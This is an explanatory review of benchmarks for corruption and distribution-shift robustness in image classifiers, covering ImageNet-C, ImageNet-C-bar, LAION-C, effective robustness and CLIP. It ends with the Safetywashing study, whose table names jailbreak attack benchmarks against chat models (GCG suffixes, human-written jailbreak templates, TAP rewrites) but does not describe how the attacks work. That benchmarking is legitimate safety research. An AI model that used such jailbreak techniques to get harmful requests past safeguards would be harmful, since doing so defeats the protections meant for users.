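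However, averages could also hide poor results in the speech tests. *An Adaptive Psychoacoustic Model for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2016) reports a recognition rate of 86.6% in airport noise on Aurora-2, averaged over five noise levels. At the loudest of these levels, where the noise is as strong as the speech, the rate was 59.4%. At a still louder level, which was tested but left out of the average, it was 24.2%. *An Overview of Noise-Robust Automatic Speech Recognition* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2013), which Hendrycks and Dietterich cite, describes the goal as coping with "the full range of real-world noise", but a good average doesn't guarantee this.

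These are good reasons to test on common damage and to keep the list fixed, but not to average the results. Researchers could instead report the worst of the 15 corruptions, which would be just as hard to cherry-pick. This can change how the networks rank. VGG-19 with batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, has an mCE of 81.6, which beats ResNet-18's 84.7, but its worst CE is 94, against 91 for ResNet-18. The ranking also depends on whether the errors are divided by AlexNet's. By raw error, the VGG network is ahead again, with about 81% on its worst corruption against 84%. Measurement noise is not much of an obstacle to using the worst result, because with 50,000 images in every condition, chance typically moves an error rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

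The best argument for an average is that it predicts how often a classifier will be wrong in use. The definition of corruption robustness introduced with mCE serves this purpose because it weights corruptions by roughly how often they occur in the real world. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021) adopts the same definition for video. But mCE doesn't use these frequencies. It gives equal weight to snow and changes in brightness, and adds up mild and extreme severities as if they were equally common.

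This can make a large difference. Suppose changes in brightness damage a camera's images nine times as often as snow does, and nothing else damages them. With the error rates in the table, ResNet-50 would get about 36% of the damaged images wrong, but weighting the two corruptions equally would give an estimate of 50%. In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) criticise mCE on these grounds and add that corruptions differ in how much harm they cause. They reviewed 53 studies and found that researchers rarely examined how likely their artificial corruptions were in reality.

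Equal weights are a reasonable default because no set of weights would suit everyone, since snow is common in Norway and rare in Egypt. That is also a reason to report the result for the worst condition, which needs no weights. mCE is a convenient summary of 15 results, but it does not predict errors in use or give a lower limit on performance.

### Had networks become more robust?

A network can improve its mCE simply by getting better at recognising objects in general. To separate this from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a further score, relative mCE, which counts only the mistakes that the damage adds. For each corruption they calculate

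$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

where *E*<sub>clean</sub> is the error rate on undamaged images, and then average over the 15 types as before. Gaussian noise, for example, raises ResNet-50's error from 23.9% to about 71%, an increase of 47 points. It raises AlexNet's from 43.5% to 88.6%, an increase of 45. The ratio gives ResNet-50 a relative CE of 104 on this corruption, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100.

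| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE improved by 23 points while relative mCE got slightly worse. A caption in the paper says the relative scores suggest that robustness in itself "declined", but the main text says it "barely changed". "Barely changed" fits the ResNets better, since corruption adds about 37 points to ResNet-50's average error and 35 to AlexNet's. Either way, most of the apparent progress in robustness came from better recognition of ordinary images.

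The DenseNets and ResNeXts, which combine more information from different layers and branches, were exceptions to the pattern. ResNeXt-50 is only one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, but its mCE is 8.5 points lower and its relative mCE is 16 points lower. So mCE can reveal differences between models that clean accuracy doesn't, and researchers later designed a measure called effective robustness to isolate them.

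Relative mCE would make a poor headline score on its own. A program that gave every image the same label would be wrong 99.9% of the time on clean and corrupted images alike, so it would get a perfect relative mCE of zero, even though its ordinary mCE would be about 129. Relative mCE also gives large weights to corruptions that hardly affected AlexNet. SqueezeNet's relative mCE is 17.9 points worse than AlexNet's, and nearly half of that gap comes from JPEG compression.

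Hendrycks and Dietterich also released ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark that tests whether a network's answers are stable. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames in which an image changes slightly, for example by tilting or by sliding one pixel at a time. The main score takes the rate at which the predicted label changes from one frame to the next (or, for noise, from the clean image to a noisy one), divides it by AlexNet's rate, and averages the results over ten kinds of change. When images gradually changed in size, ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Newer networks had clearly improved, with ResNet-50 scoring 58.0 against AlexNet's 100. However, the score doesn't measure whether the answers are right, so a network that gives the same wrong label in every frame gets a perfect score.

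ImageNet-P attracted few entries on the project's page. The ImageNet-C leaderboard there ranks methods by mCE and lists their error on clean images, but leaves out relative mCE. Its best entry, which combines the training methods DeepAugment and AugMix, lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 53.6. Larger networks trained on extra data have reached much lower scores, and another leaderboard, *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, lists 28.2 for the 2023 model DINOv2. General improvements in recognition may explain much of DINOv2's score, but they can't explain the gain from DeepAugment and AugMix, because the ResNet-50 trained with them had slightly higher error on clean images than the ordinary one. That gain must come from handling corruptions better, though perhaps only corruptions like ImageNet-C's. Researchers later tested this possibility with ImageNet-C-bar, a suite of different corruptions.

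## Do better corruption scores carry over to corruptions not in the suite?

The training methods that improved ImageNet-C scores between 2019 and 2021 also helped with corruptions outside the suite, but most helped only about half as much, and one barely helped. The question is harder to answer for newer models, because they learn from web images that already include plenty of blur, noise and fog.

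### Training on altered images

Much of the early progress came from data augmentation, which means training a network on altered copies of its training images. A photograph of a dog flipped left to right still shows a dog, so developers get an extra example without collecting or labeling another photograph. Methods aimed at corruption suites alter the images far more drastically.

Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, added random noise to a single square patch of each training image. Adding noise to the whole image makes a network more robust to noise but less accurate on clean photographs, and confining it to a patch largely avoids the loss of accuracy. This method, Patch Gaussian, lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 75.3 to 71.4. The team checked whether it helped only with noise, and found that mCE on the other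 12 corruptions also fell, from 76.3 to 73.6. That is an improvement of about 3 points, compared with about 9 on the three noise corruptions, as calculated from their figures. They also tuned the method on images with Gaussian noise, arguing that this would keep them from overfitting to the benchmark, but Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions.

Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, were stricter. They ruled out operations that overlapped with ImageNet-C, including changes to contrast and brightness, and used no noise or blur. AugMix makes three altered versions of each training image, applying one to three random operations to each, such as rotating the picture, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of colours. It blends the three versions in random proportions, then blends the result with the original. The network trains on the original and two such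 blends, with a penalty for giving them different predictions. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 80.6 to 68.4, and it also made slightly fewer mistakes on clean images. (The starting scores differ because the two teams trained their ordinary ResNet-50s differently.)

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which uses one network to make training images for another. It passes each photograph through a network built to compress or enlarge images, while randomly altering that network, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. The resulting images are distorted but still recognisable. Training on these together with AugMix's blends gave ResNet-50 its mCE of 53.6. Neither method applies any of ImageNet-C's corruptions.

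### Damage that looks alike

Keeping the test's corruptions out of training may not be enough, as Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained several networks, each on images altered by a single basic operation, and tested them on motion blur, which none had trained on. The networks trained on geometric changes, such as shifted images, did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained on colour changes did no better. This is probably because the training method overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid copies of a shifted photograph look a lot like motion blur.

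To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues took an ordinary classifier and used the numbers in its last hidden layer, which it computes just before choosing a label, as a description of each image. Call this description *f̂*(*x*). They then described a transform *t*, such as a particular blur, by the average change it makes to the descriptions of a fixed sample of images:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

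Two transforms are similar if these average changes are close together, even if the programs behind them have nothing in common.

An augmentation method produces many different transforms, and only some of them will resemble a given corruption. Mintun and colleagues therefore measured the distance from the corruption to the closest transform in a large sample. They call this the minimal sample distance (MSD):

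$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A \sim p_a} \Big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \Big\|$$

Here *p<sub>a</sub>* is the random process that generates the method's transforms, and *A* is a sample of transforms from it (100,000 in the main experiments). The process *p<sub>c</sub>* generates versions of the corruption, and the formula averages their descriptions. The double bars mean straight-line distance.

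They used the minimum because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over an image, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. The distance between the averages of the two processes would not reflect this, because that distance grows steadily as the noisy images become rarer.

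Mintun and colleagues next trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible subsets of AugMix's nine basic operations. For each of the 15 corruptions, they compared the subsets' MSD to the corruption with the networks' error on it, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if ranking the subsets by distance gives the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and reached 0.90 for impulse noise, but it was weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35).

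This correlation could have another cause. For example, subsets with more operations might be both closer to the corruptions and better for training in general. An experiment by Mintun and colleagues makes that less likely, because it varied similarity directly. They sorted 100,000 AugMix transforms by their distance to the test corruptions and trained networks on only part of the list. Compared with the full method, networks trained on about 100 of the closest transforms did around one percentage point better, while those trained on the most distant ones did around five points worse.

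### A suite of unfamiliar corruptions

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. To test this, Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns found online. They sampled 100,000 possible suites of ten and kept only those on which an ordinary network's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. In each suite, they measured the distance from every new corruption to the nearest one in ImageNet-C, then chose the ten corruptions that added most to the distance. These ten make up ImageNet-C-bar and include checkerboards, sparkles and concentric waves.

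Matching the difficulty mattered because otherwise a drop in performance might only mean that the new test was harder. The researchers also fixed the selection procedure before seeing how any augmentation method performed on the new suite.

The table shows plain error rates for ResNet-50, not mCE. Many newer networks do better, but these scores are still an unusually clean test of whether gains carry over. The last two columns show the improvement over ordinary training in percentage points.

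| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
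| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AutoAugment trains on combinations of simple operations chosen by an automatic search, and Stylized-ImageNet trains on photographs repainted in the styles of artworks. The gains for ANT and the two DeepAugment rows are approximate because those networks were pretrained with different settings.

Every method lost part of its advantage on the new suite. AugMix and Patch Gaussian had practically the same error on ImageNet-C, but on the new suite AugMix kept about 60% of its advantage and Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth.

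Even that eighth depends on two of the ten new corruptions, a checkerboard and a noise called "blue noise sample". Without them, Patch Gaussian's gain over ordinary training would shrink from 1.1 points to 0.2, with an error of 57.2% against 57.4%. Most of the gain came from the noise, on which its error was 60.3%, against 68.6% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues concede that this noise is similar in concept to impulse noise, one of ImageNet-C's own corruptions, and that their distance measure may not have captured the similarity. AutoAugment's gain also nearly disappears without the two corruptions, whereas AugMix still has an error of 54.3%.

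Average error can also fall while the highest error on any one corruption rises or barely changes. AutoAugment lowered average error on the new suite by 2 points but raised error on the hardest corruption, the concentric waves, from 84.7% to 86.5%. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment lowered the average by 2.7 points but lowered the highest error only from 74.7% to 74.3%.

Still, the broader methods clearly helped on corruptions outside the old suite. DeepAugment with AugMix gained 9.4 points on the unfamiliar corruptions, more than AugMix alone had gained on the familiar ones. Mintun and colleagues suggest that a method with a wider range of alterations is more likely to include one that resembles a new corruption. Widening the range also does little harm, since a network needs only a few relevant examples.

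Models whose robustness came mainly from something else, such as a different architecture or more training data, did not get consistently worse. Across five of them, error on the new suite ranged from 1.1 points higher than on ImageNet-C to 3.4 points lower, which is further evidence that the new suite is not simply harder. Switching suites can also change which model does better. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix had 41.0% error, while a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, had 44.5%. On ImageNet-C-bar, the ResNet-50 had 48.3% error and the transformer had 41.1%.

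### Holding out whole kinds of damage

Mintun and colleagues propose treating kinds of corruption the way researchers already treat images. In their analogy, the augmentation operations are the training set and the corruptions are the test set. Both are tiny, with about ten operations and 15 corruptions. Few researchers would tune a method on 15 examples and then report its score on the same 15, so a corruption benchmark would need two dissimilar groups of corruptions, one for developing methods and one for the final test.

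ImageNet-C includes four extra corruptions for tuning, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the main 15 to test whether scores carry over. *BIRD* (2025) still uses them as such a test. It trains a teacher network on the main corruptions, transfers the teacher's robustness to a student network, and tests the student on the extra four. The teacher's training includes Gaussian noise, for instance, and the student's test includes speckle noise. *CORE-STACK+* (2026) instead reports a score over 19 corruptions, including extras such as speckle noise and spatter, so these can no longer be used for tuning.

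Other researchers now test on both the old and new suites, as *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) does for small images. On ImageNet, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report mCE for both in *Suppress and Diversify*, and the gains still carry over unevenly. Early in training, their method keeps the parts of a network's first stage that are least disturbed by damaged images and replaces the rest with altered copies of the parts it kept. Across 11 combinations of network and training recipe, it improved every ImageNet-C score, by 3.7 points on average. On ImageNet-C-bar, the average gain was 1.1 points, and four of the 11 scores got worse. Adding the method to AugMix, for example, lowered mCE from 72.8 to 68.1 on the old suite but raised it from 74.8 to 75.4 on the new one. With ConvNeXt, the gains were nearly equal, at 2.9 and 3.0 points, and the resulting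 scores of 50.7 and 50.1 were the best in the comparison.

Testing on a second public suite only partly solves the problem, since researchers can tune their methods to that one too. Another safeguard is to train only on clean images, as *ODF-Net* (2026) does, so that no augmentation aimed at corruptions can resemble the test, but this excludes some useful methods as well as misleading ones.

### Models that learned from the web

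Testing on held-out corruptions only works if researchers know what a model was trained on. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer new to models trained on hundreds of millions of web images. They searched LAION-400M, a public dataset of such images, for the corruptions' names and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. A model might therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because its training data included similar pictures.

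Li and colleagues built a replacement, LAION-C, from six distortions too strange to be common online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with small patches cut from other photographs. The other four add geometric shapes, break the image into vertical lines, imitate a digital glitch, or lighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. On a standard measure of the difference between image collections, LAION-C was about 70 from the web images, while ImageNet-C was about 40. To check that the task was possible, they trained one model on the six distortions, and its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%. This also shows how much a model can gain from familiarity with a test's distortions.

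It does not prove that web-trained models' ImageNet-C scores come from familiarity with damaged pictures. Researchers could settle that by training a model on a web collection with the damaged pictures removed. DINOv2 still has the best mCE in *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, at 28.2, although newer models may well do better. The third-place model, from 2022, has an mCE of 31.4 and its entry lists no extra training data, which is some evidence against a simple version of the argument.

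Training on web images doesn't guarantee a good score either. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on web images and their captions, averaged only 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Its accuracy was 55.0% on images with altered brightness and 13.0% under Gaussian noise. TDA, a technique that adapts the model during testing, raised the average to 25.8% but lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise to 9.6%. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) still describes ImageNet-C as a standard benchmark, so results like these continue to affect which methods look robust.

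LAION-C asks models to sort images into 16 broad classes. In the 2025 tests, EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, did best with 67.5% accuracy, while ResNet-50 reached 19.9%. The chat models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.1% and 50.2%, but both date from 2024 and their successors may do much better. The best of 19 human volunteers, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, scored 55.2%. Li and colleagues found these results reassuring, since the distortions were probably not in the models' training data. They also suspect that models succeed partly by using the background, because the pasted patches hide more than 90% of the object at the highest intensity.

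LAION-C is less useful than ImageNet-C-bar for measuring how much of a gain carries over, because its difficulty was not matched to ImageNet-C's. Its strongest distortions are so severe that either people or a standard model could only guess. A model's lower accuracy on LAION-C therefore doesn't show that its robustness failed to carry over. The rankings are more informative. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between ImageNet-C and LAION-C was 0.66, which means that about 83% of pairs of models came in the same order on both.

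A model with a good average can still fail badly on one distortion. BEiT-v2-L, another vision transformer, averaged 47.7% on LAION-C, slightly better than the average volunteer, and scored at least 43.8% on five of the six distortions. On the sixth, which covers pictures in geometric shapes, it scored 11.8%, compared with about 6% for guessing.

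## Do robustness scores measure anything beyond ordinary accuracy?

Many robustness scores measure little beyond ordinary accuracy. As with mCE, a model's score on other shifted data usually improves when the model gets better at recognising ordinary photographs. Relative mCE had corrected for this on artificially damaged images. From 2020, researchers made a similar correction for naturally occurring shifts, and most of the methods that had looked robust no longer did.

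### Which of two models is more robust?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two models. The first gets 80% of ordinary test images right and 75% of shifted ones, and the second gets 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Taori and colleagues call the first model more robust, because a model that is 10 points better on ordinary images should lead by more than 1 point on shifted ones.

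To work out how big a lead to expect, they look at models that developers trained in the standard way, with no special effort at robustness. Let acc<sub>1</sub>(*f*) be the accuracy of model *f* on the ordinary test and acc<sub>2</sub>(*f*) its accuracy on the shifted one. They fit a curve *β* that predicts the second figure from the first. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on shifted data beyond that prediction:

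$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Replacing each accuracy *a* with its logit, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and turns the curve into a straight line. Suppose this line has a slope of one and passes through the second model. It then predicts 58.5% accuracy on shifted images for a model with 80% on ordinary ones. The first model's effective robustness is therefore 16.5 points, and the second model's is zero.

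Effective robustness can go up while a model gets worse. Miller, Taori and colleagues point out in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that mixing random guesses into a model's predictions can raise it. If the second model guessed among 1,000 classes on half of all images, its accuracy would fall to about 45% on ordinary images and 38% on shifted ones. The line predicts only 22% on shifted images for a model that gets 45% on ordinary ones, so the second model's effective robustness would rise from zero to about 16 points.

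Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is simply the change in shifted accuracy when someone applies a robustness method to a model *f* and gets a new model *f*′:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

The guessing trick would have a relative robustness of −38 points. A useful method should improve both measures.

### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that used some robustness method and 30 trained on much more data than usual. Most of the conditions were artificial, such as noise, blur and adversarial changes, but seven used only unaltered images. One was ImageNetV2, a new test set that researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. Another was ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects against random backgrounds and from unusual angles.

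On ImageNetV2, the standard models lay almost exactly on the line, with an *r*² of 1.00 to two decimal places, where 1 means that ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy perfectly. On ObjectNet, *r*² was 0.95. Most models with a robustness method lay on or near the same lines, so the methods added little or no robustness beyond what ordinary accuracy predicted. The models had room to improve, since people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while a typical model scores about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2.

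Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 image classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points, and one trained on 300 million pictures from Google's private collection gained 1.1. Another network trained on the same Google collection scored −0.23, so quantity alone was not enough. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same.

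They also checked whether robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and on image corruptions was only 0.24, and for adversarial attacks it was −0.05. These figures are low partly because hardly any model had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so there was little to predict. They are good evidence that the methods of the time had not solved natural shifts, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated.

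One of the natural tests also measured worst-case performance, scoring each model on whichever nearby frame it handled worst in short stretches of video. Models trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset, but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points for a standard network design. Their accuracy dropped less from frame to frame, but the training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that they still got fewer worst frames right.

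### Why did some artificial gains carry over?

Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in the 2020 paper that introduced DeepAugment. They built ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix cut ResNet-50's error on these from 63.9% to 53.2%. Its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.0%, so better general recognition can't explain the gain.

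They also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every kind of method that had helped on ImageNet-C's artificial blur and other damage also helped on these photographs. They took this as a "resounding validation" of artificial benchmarks.

Their other results were less encouraging. They trained networks to recognise types of shop from street photographs taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico, then tested them on photographs from France. The table shows error rates for ResNet-50.

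| Training method | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Shops in North America | Shops in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |

All three methods reduced error by at least 5 points on ImageNet-R, but on images from France the best of them reduced it by only 1.3 points and the other two increased it. On clothing photographs with changed angles, sizes and framing, the gains were about what better ordinary accuracy would predict.

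Hendrycks and colleagues favour an explanation based on texture. Networks rely heavily on surface texture to recognise objects, and these training methods distort it, which should push a network towards using shape. That would help with a cartoon of a dog, whose texture is wrong, but not with French shopfronts, which differ in architecture. Hendrycks and colleagues also blame researchers for wanting a single benchmark to settle the question, and note that ImageNetV2 may be a poor choice. Other researchers had found biases in how its makers selected the images, and estimated that correcting for them would shrink the drop in accuracy from 11–14 points to 3.6.

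The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues tested DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-R and measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points, but the largest gain, 29.1 points, came from extra training data. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that pretraining on Instagram pictures cut a large network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. They did not count this as clear evidence of robustness, because Instagram is full of cartoons and artworks. With a more controlled collection of ten times as many labelled images as usual, the improvement was only about one point.

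The results fit Mintun and colleagues' finding that training on altered images helped most with artificial corruptions that resembled the alterations. Gains on artificial corruptions can carry over to real images, but a method's average over 15 corruptions is a poor predictor of which real shifts it will help with.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues then asked how common these straight lines are. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on many pairs of ordinary and shifted data. (They transformed accuracies with the probit, a close relative of the logit.)

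| Ordinary data | Shifted data | *R*² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new test set of the same kind (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |

Old methods such as logistic regression lay on the same CIFAR-10.2 line as modern networks. Training for longer or on more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. The satellite score is a model's accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst, so that result shows that a worst-group score can also follow ordinary accuracy closely.

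A simple problem shows how such a line can arise. Suppose each input is a list of *d* numbers, scattered with spread *σ* around a point *μ* for one class and −*μ* for the other. The shift multiplies *μ* by *α*, moves it a distance *r* in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by *γ*. For a linear classifier with weights *θ* of total length one, the two accuracies are

$$\mathrm{acc}_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma}\right) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{acc}_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{r}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta\right)$$

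where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and the probit is its inverse. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed set of weights, so *θ* · Δ is typically only about 1/√*d*. If we ignore that term, the probits of the two accuracies lie on a straight line with slope *α*/*γ*, whichever classifier we choose.

The argument fails if the direction of the shift depends on the model. An attacker who knows the weights can align Δ with them, making *θ* · Δ as large as 1 in magnitude. The relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy can then disappear, as it does for real networks under attack. Accuracy on the line is thus a finding about shifts chosen independently of the model.

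Even some of those shifts don't produce a linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy. Models with 95% accuracy on breast tissue slides from hospitals in the training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. For CIFAR-10 images with plain Gaussian noise added, the linear fit had an *R*² of only 0.44. The *R*² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

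Higher ordinary accuracy can even go with lower accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the right answer, and corrupted many of the training labels. Among networks that memorised all the corrupted labels, those with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on shifted images. The relationship was positive among networks that had not fully memorised the labels. In a simulated version of the problem, more training data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy. Choosing the model with the best ordinary score would be a mistake in such cases. Researchers also found in 2025 that pooling different kinds of shifted examples can produce a clear linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy that doesn't hold for the separate kinds.

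### What CLIP changed

In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP did much better on shifted data than its ImageNet accuracy predicted. CLIP can classify pictures "zero-shot", by choosing the class name that best matches a picture, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on seven natural shifts by up to 75%. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 6 points on ImageNetV2, compared with 12 for most earlier models.

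Much of this advantage disappeared once CLIP was adapted to ImageNet. When Radford and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, equal to roughly three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy on the natural shifts fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet but rose on ImageNetV2, the shifted test most like ImageNet, so a leaderboard based on ImageNetV2 alone would have shown an improvement.

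Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested several explanations for CLIP's robustness. To find out whether learning from language was the cause, they recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained a CLIP model on the captioned pictures. It was about as robust as ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the greater variety of its training images. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers use varied pictures from the web without labelling them by hand.

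CLIP may have done well on these tests because it was trained on similar images. To check this, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and Rusak (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed the web images most similar to the test images, so that the remaining training set was about as similar to the tests as ImageNet's is, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy dropped on some benchmarks but stayed high overall, so similarity explains only part of CLIP's success.

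The measure also becomes unreliable when models have different training data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs. The YFCC models generally seemed more robust on ImageNetV2 when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models did when the baseline was accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures. Models score lower on a baseline test that is unlike their training data, which lowers the accuracy they must exceed on the shifted test to count as robust.

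Shi and colleagues propose predicting shifted accuracy from both ordinary tests at once. In an experiment with small images, this reduced the apparent effective robustness of ImageNet-trained models from 3.9 points to 0.6, and CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models also shrank. The correction requires a test set matched to each model's training data, so outsiders can't properly calculate effective robustness for the many current commercial models whose developers keep that data secret.

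CLIP also did poorly on some unfamiliar images. It got only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits right, worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in its training data. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that, on shifts other than natural ones, CLIP was generally no more robust than comparable standard models.

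### Which robustness tests track general ability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked the same question about AI safety benchmarks in general. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting progress in general ability as progress in safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score summarising its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark. For image models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

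| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an older network got wrong | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Questions written to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | GLUE questions with typos, swapped words and other changes | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same idea with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| GCG | Harmful requests with a computer-generated suffix | −28.4% |
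| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests in templates that people wrote | −31.4% |
| PGD | Images with small pixel changes found by a search | −41.8% |
| TAP | Harmful requests that another model rewrote | −42.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so AdvGLUE's figure is about what one would expect from another capability test. The unaltered GLUE questions had nearly the same correlation (61.7%) as AdvGLUE, so the changes meant to make AdvGLUE a test of robustness barely altered what it measured.

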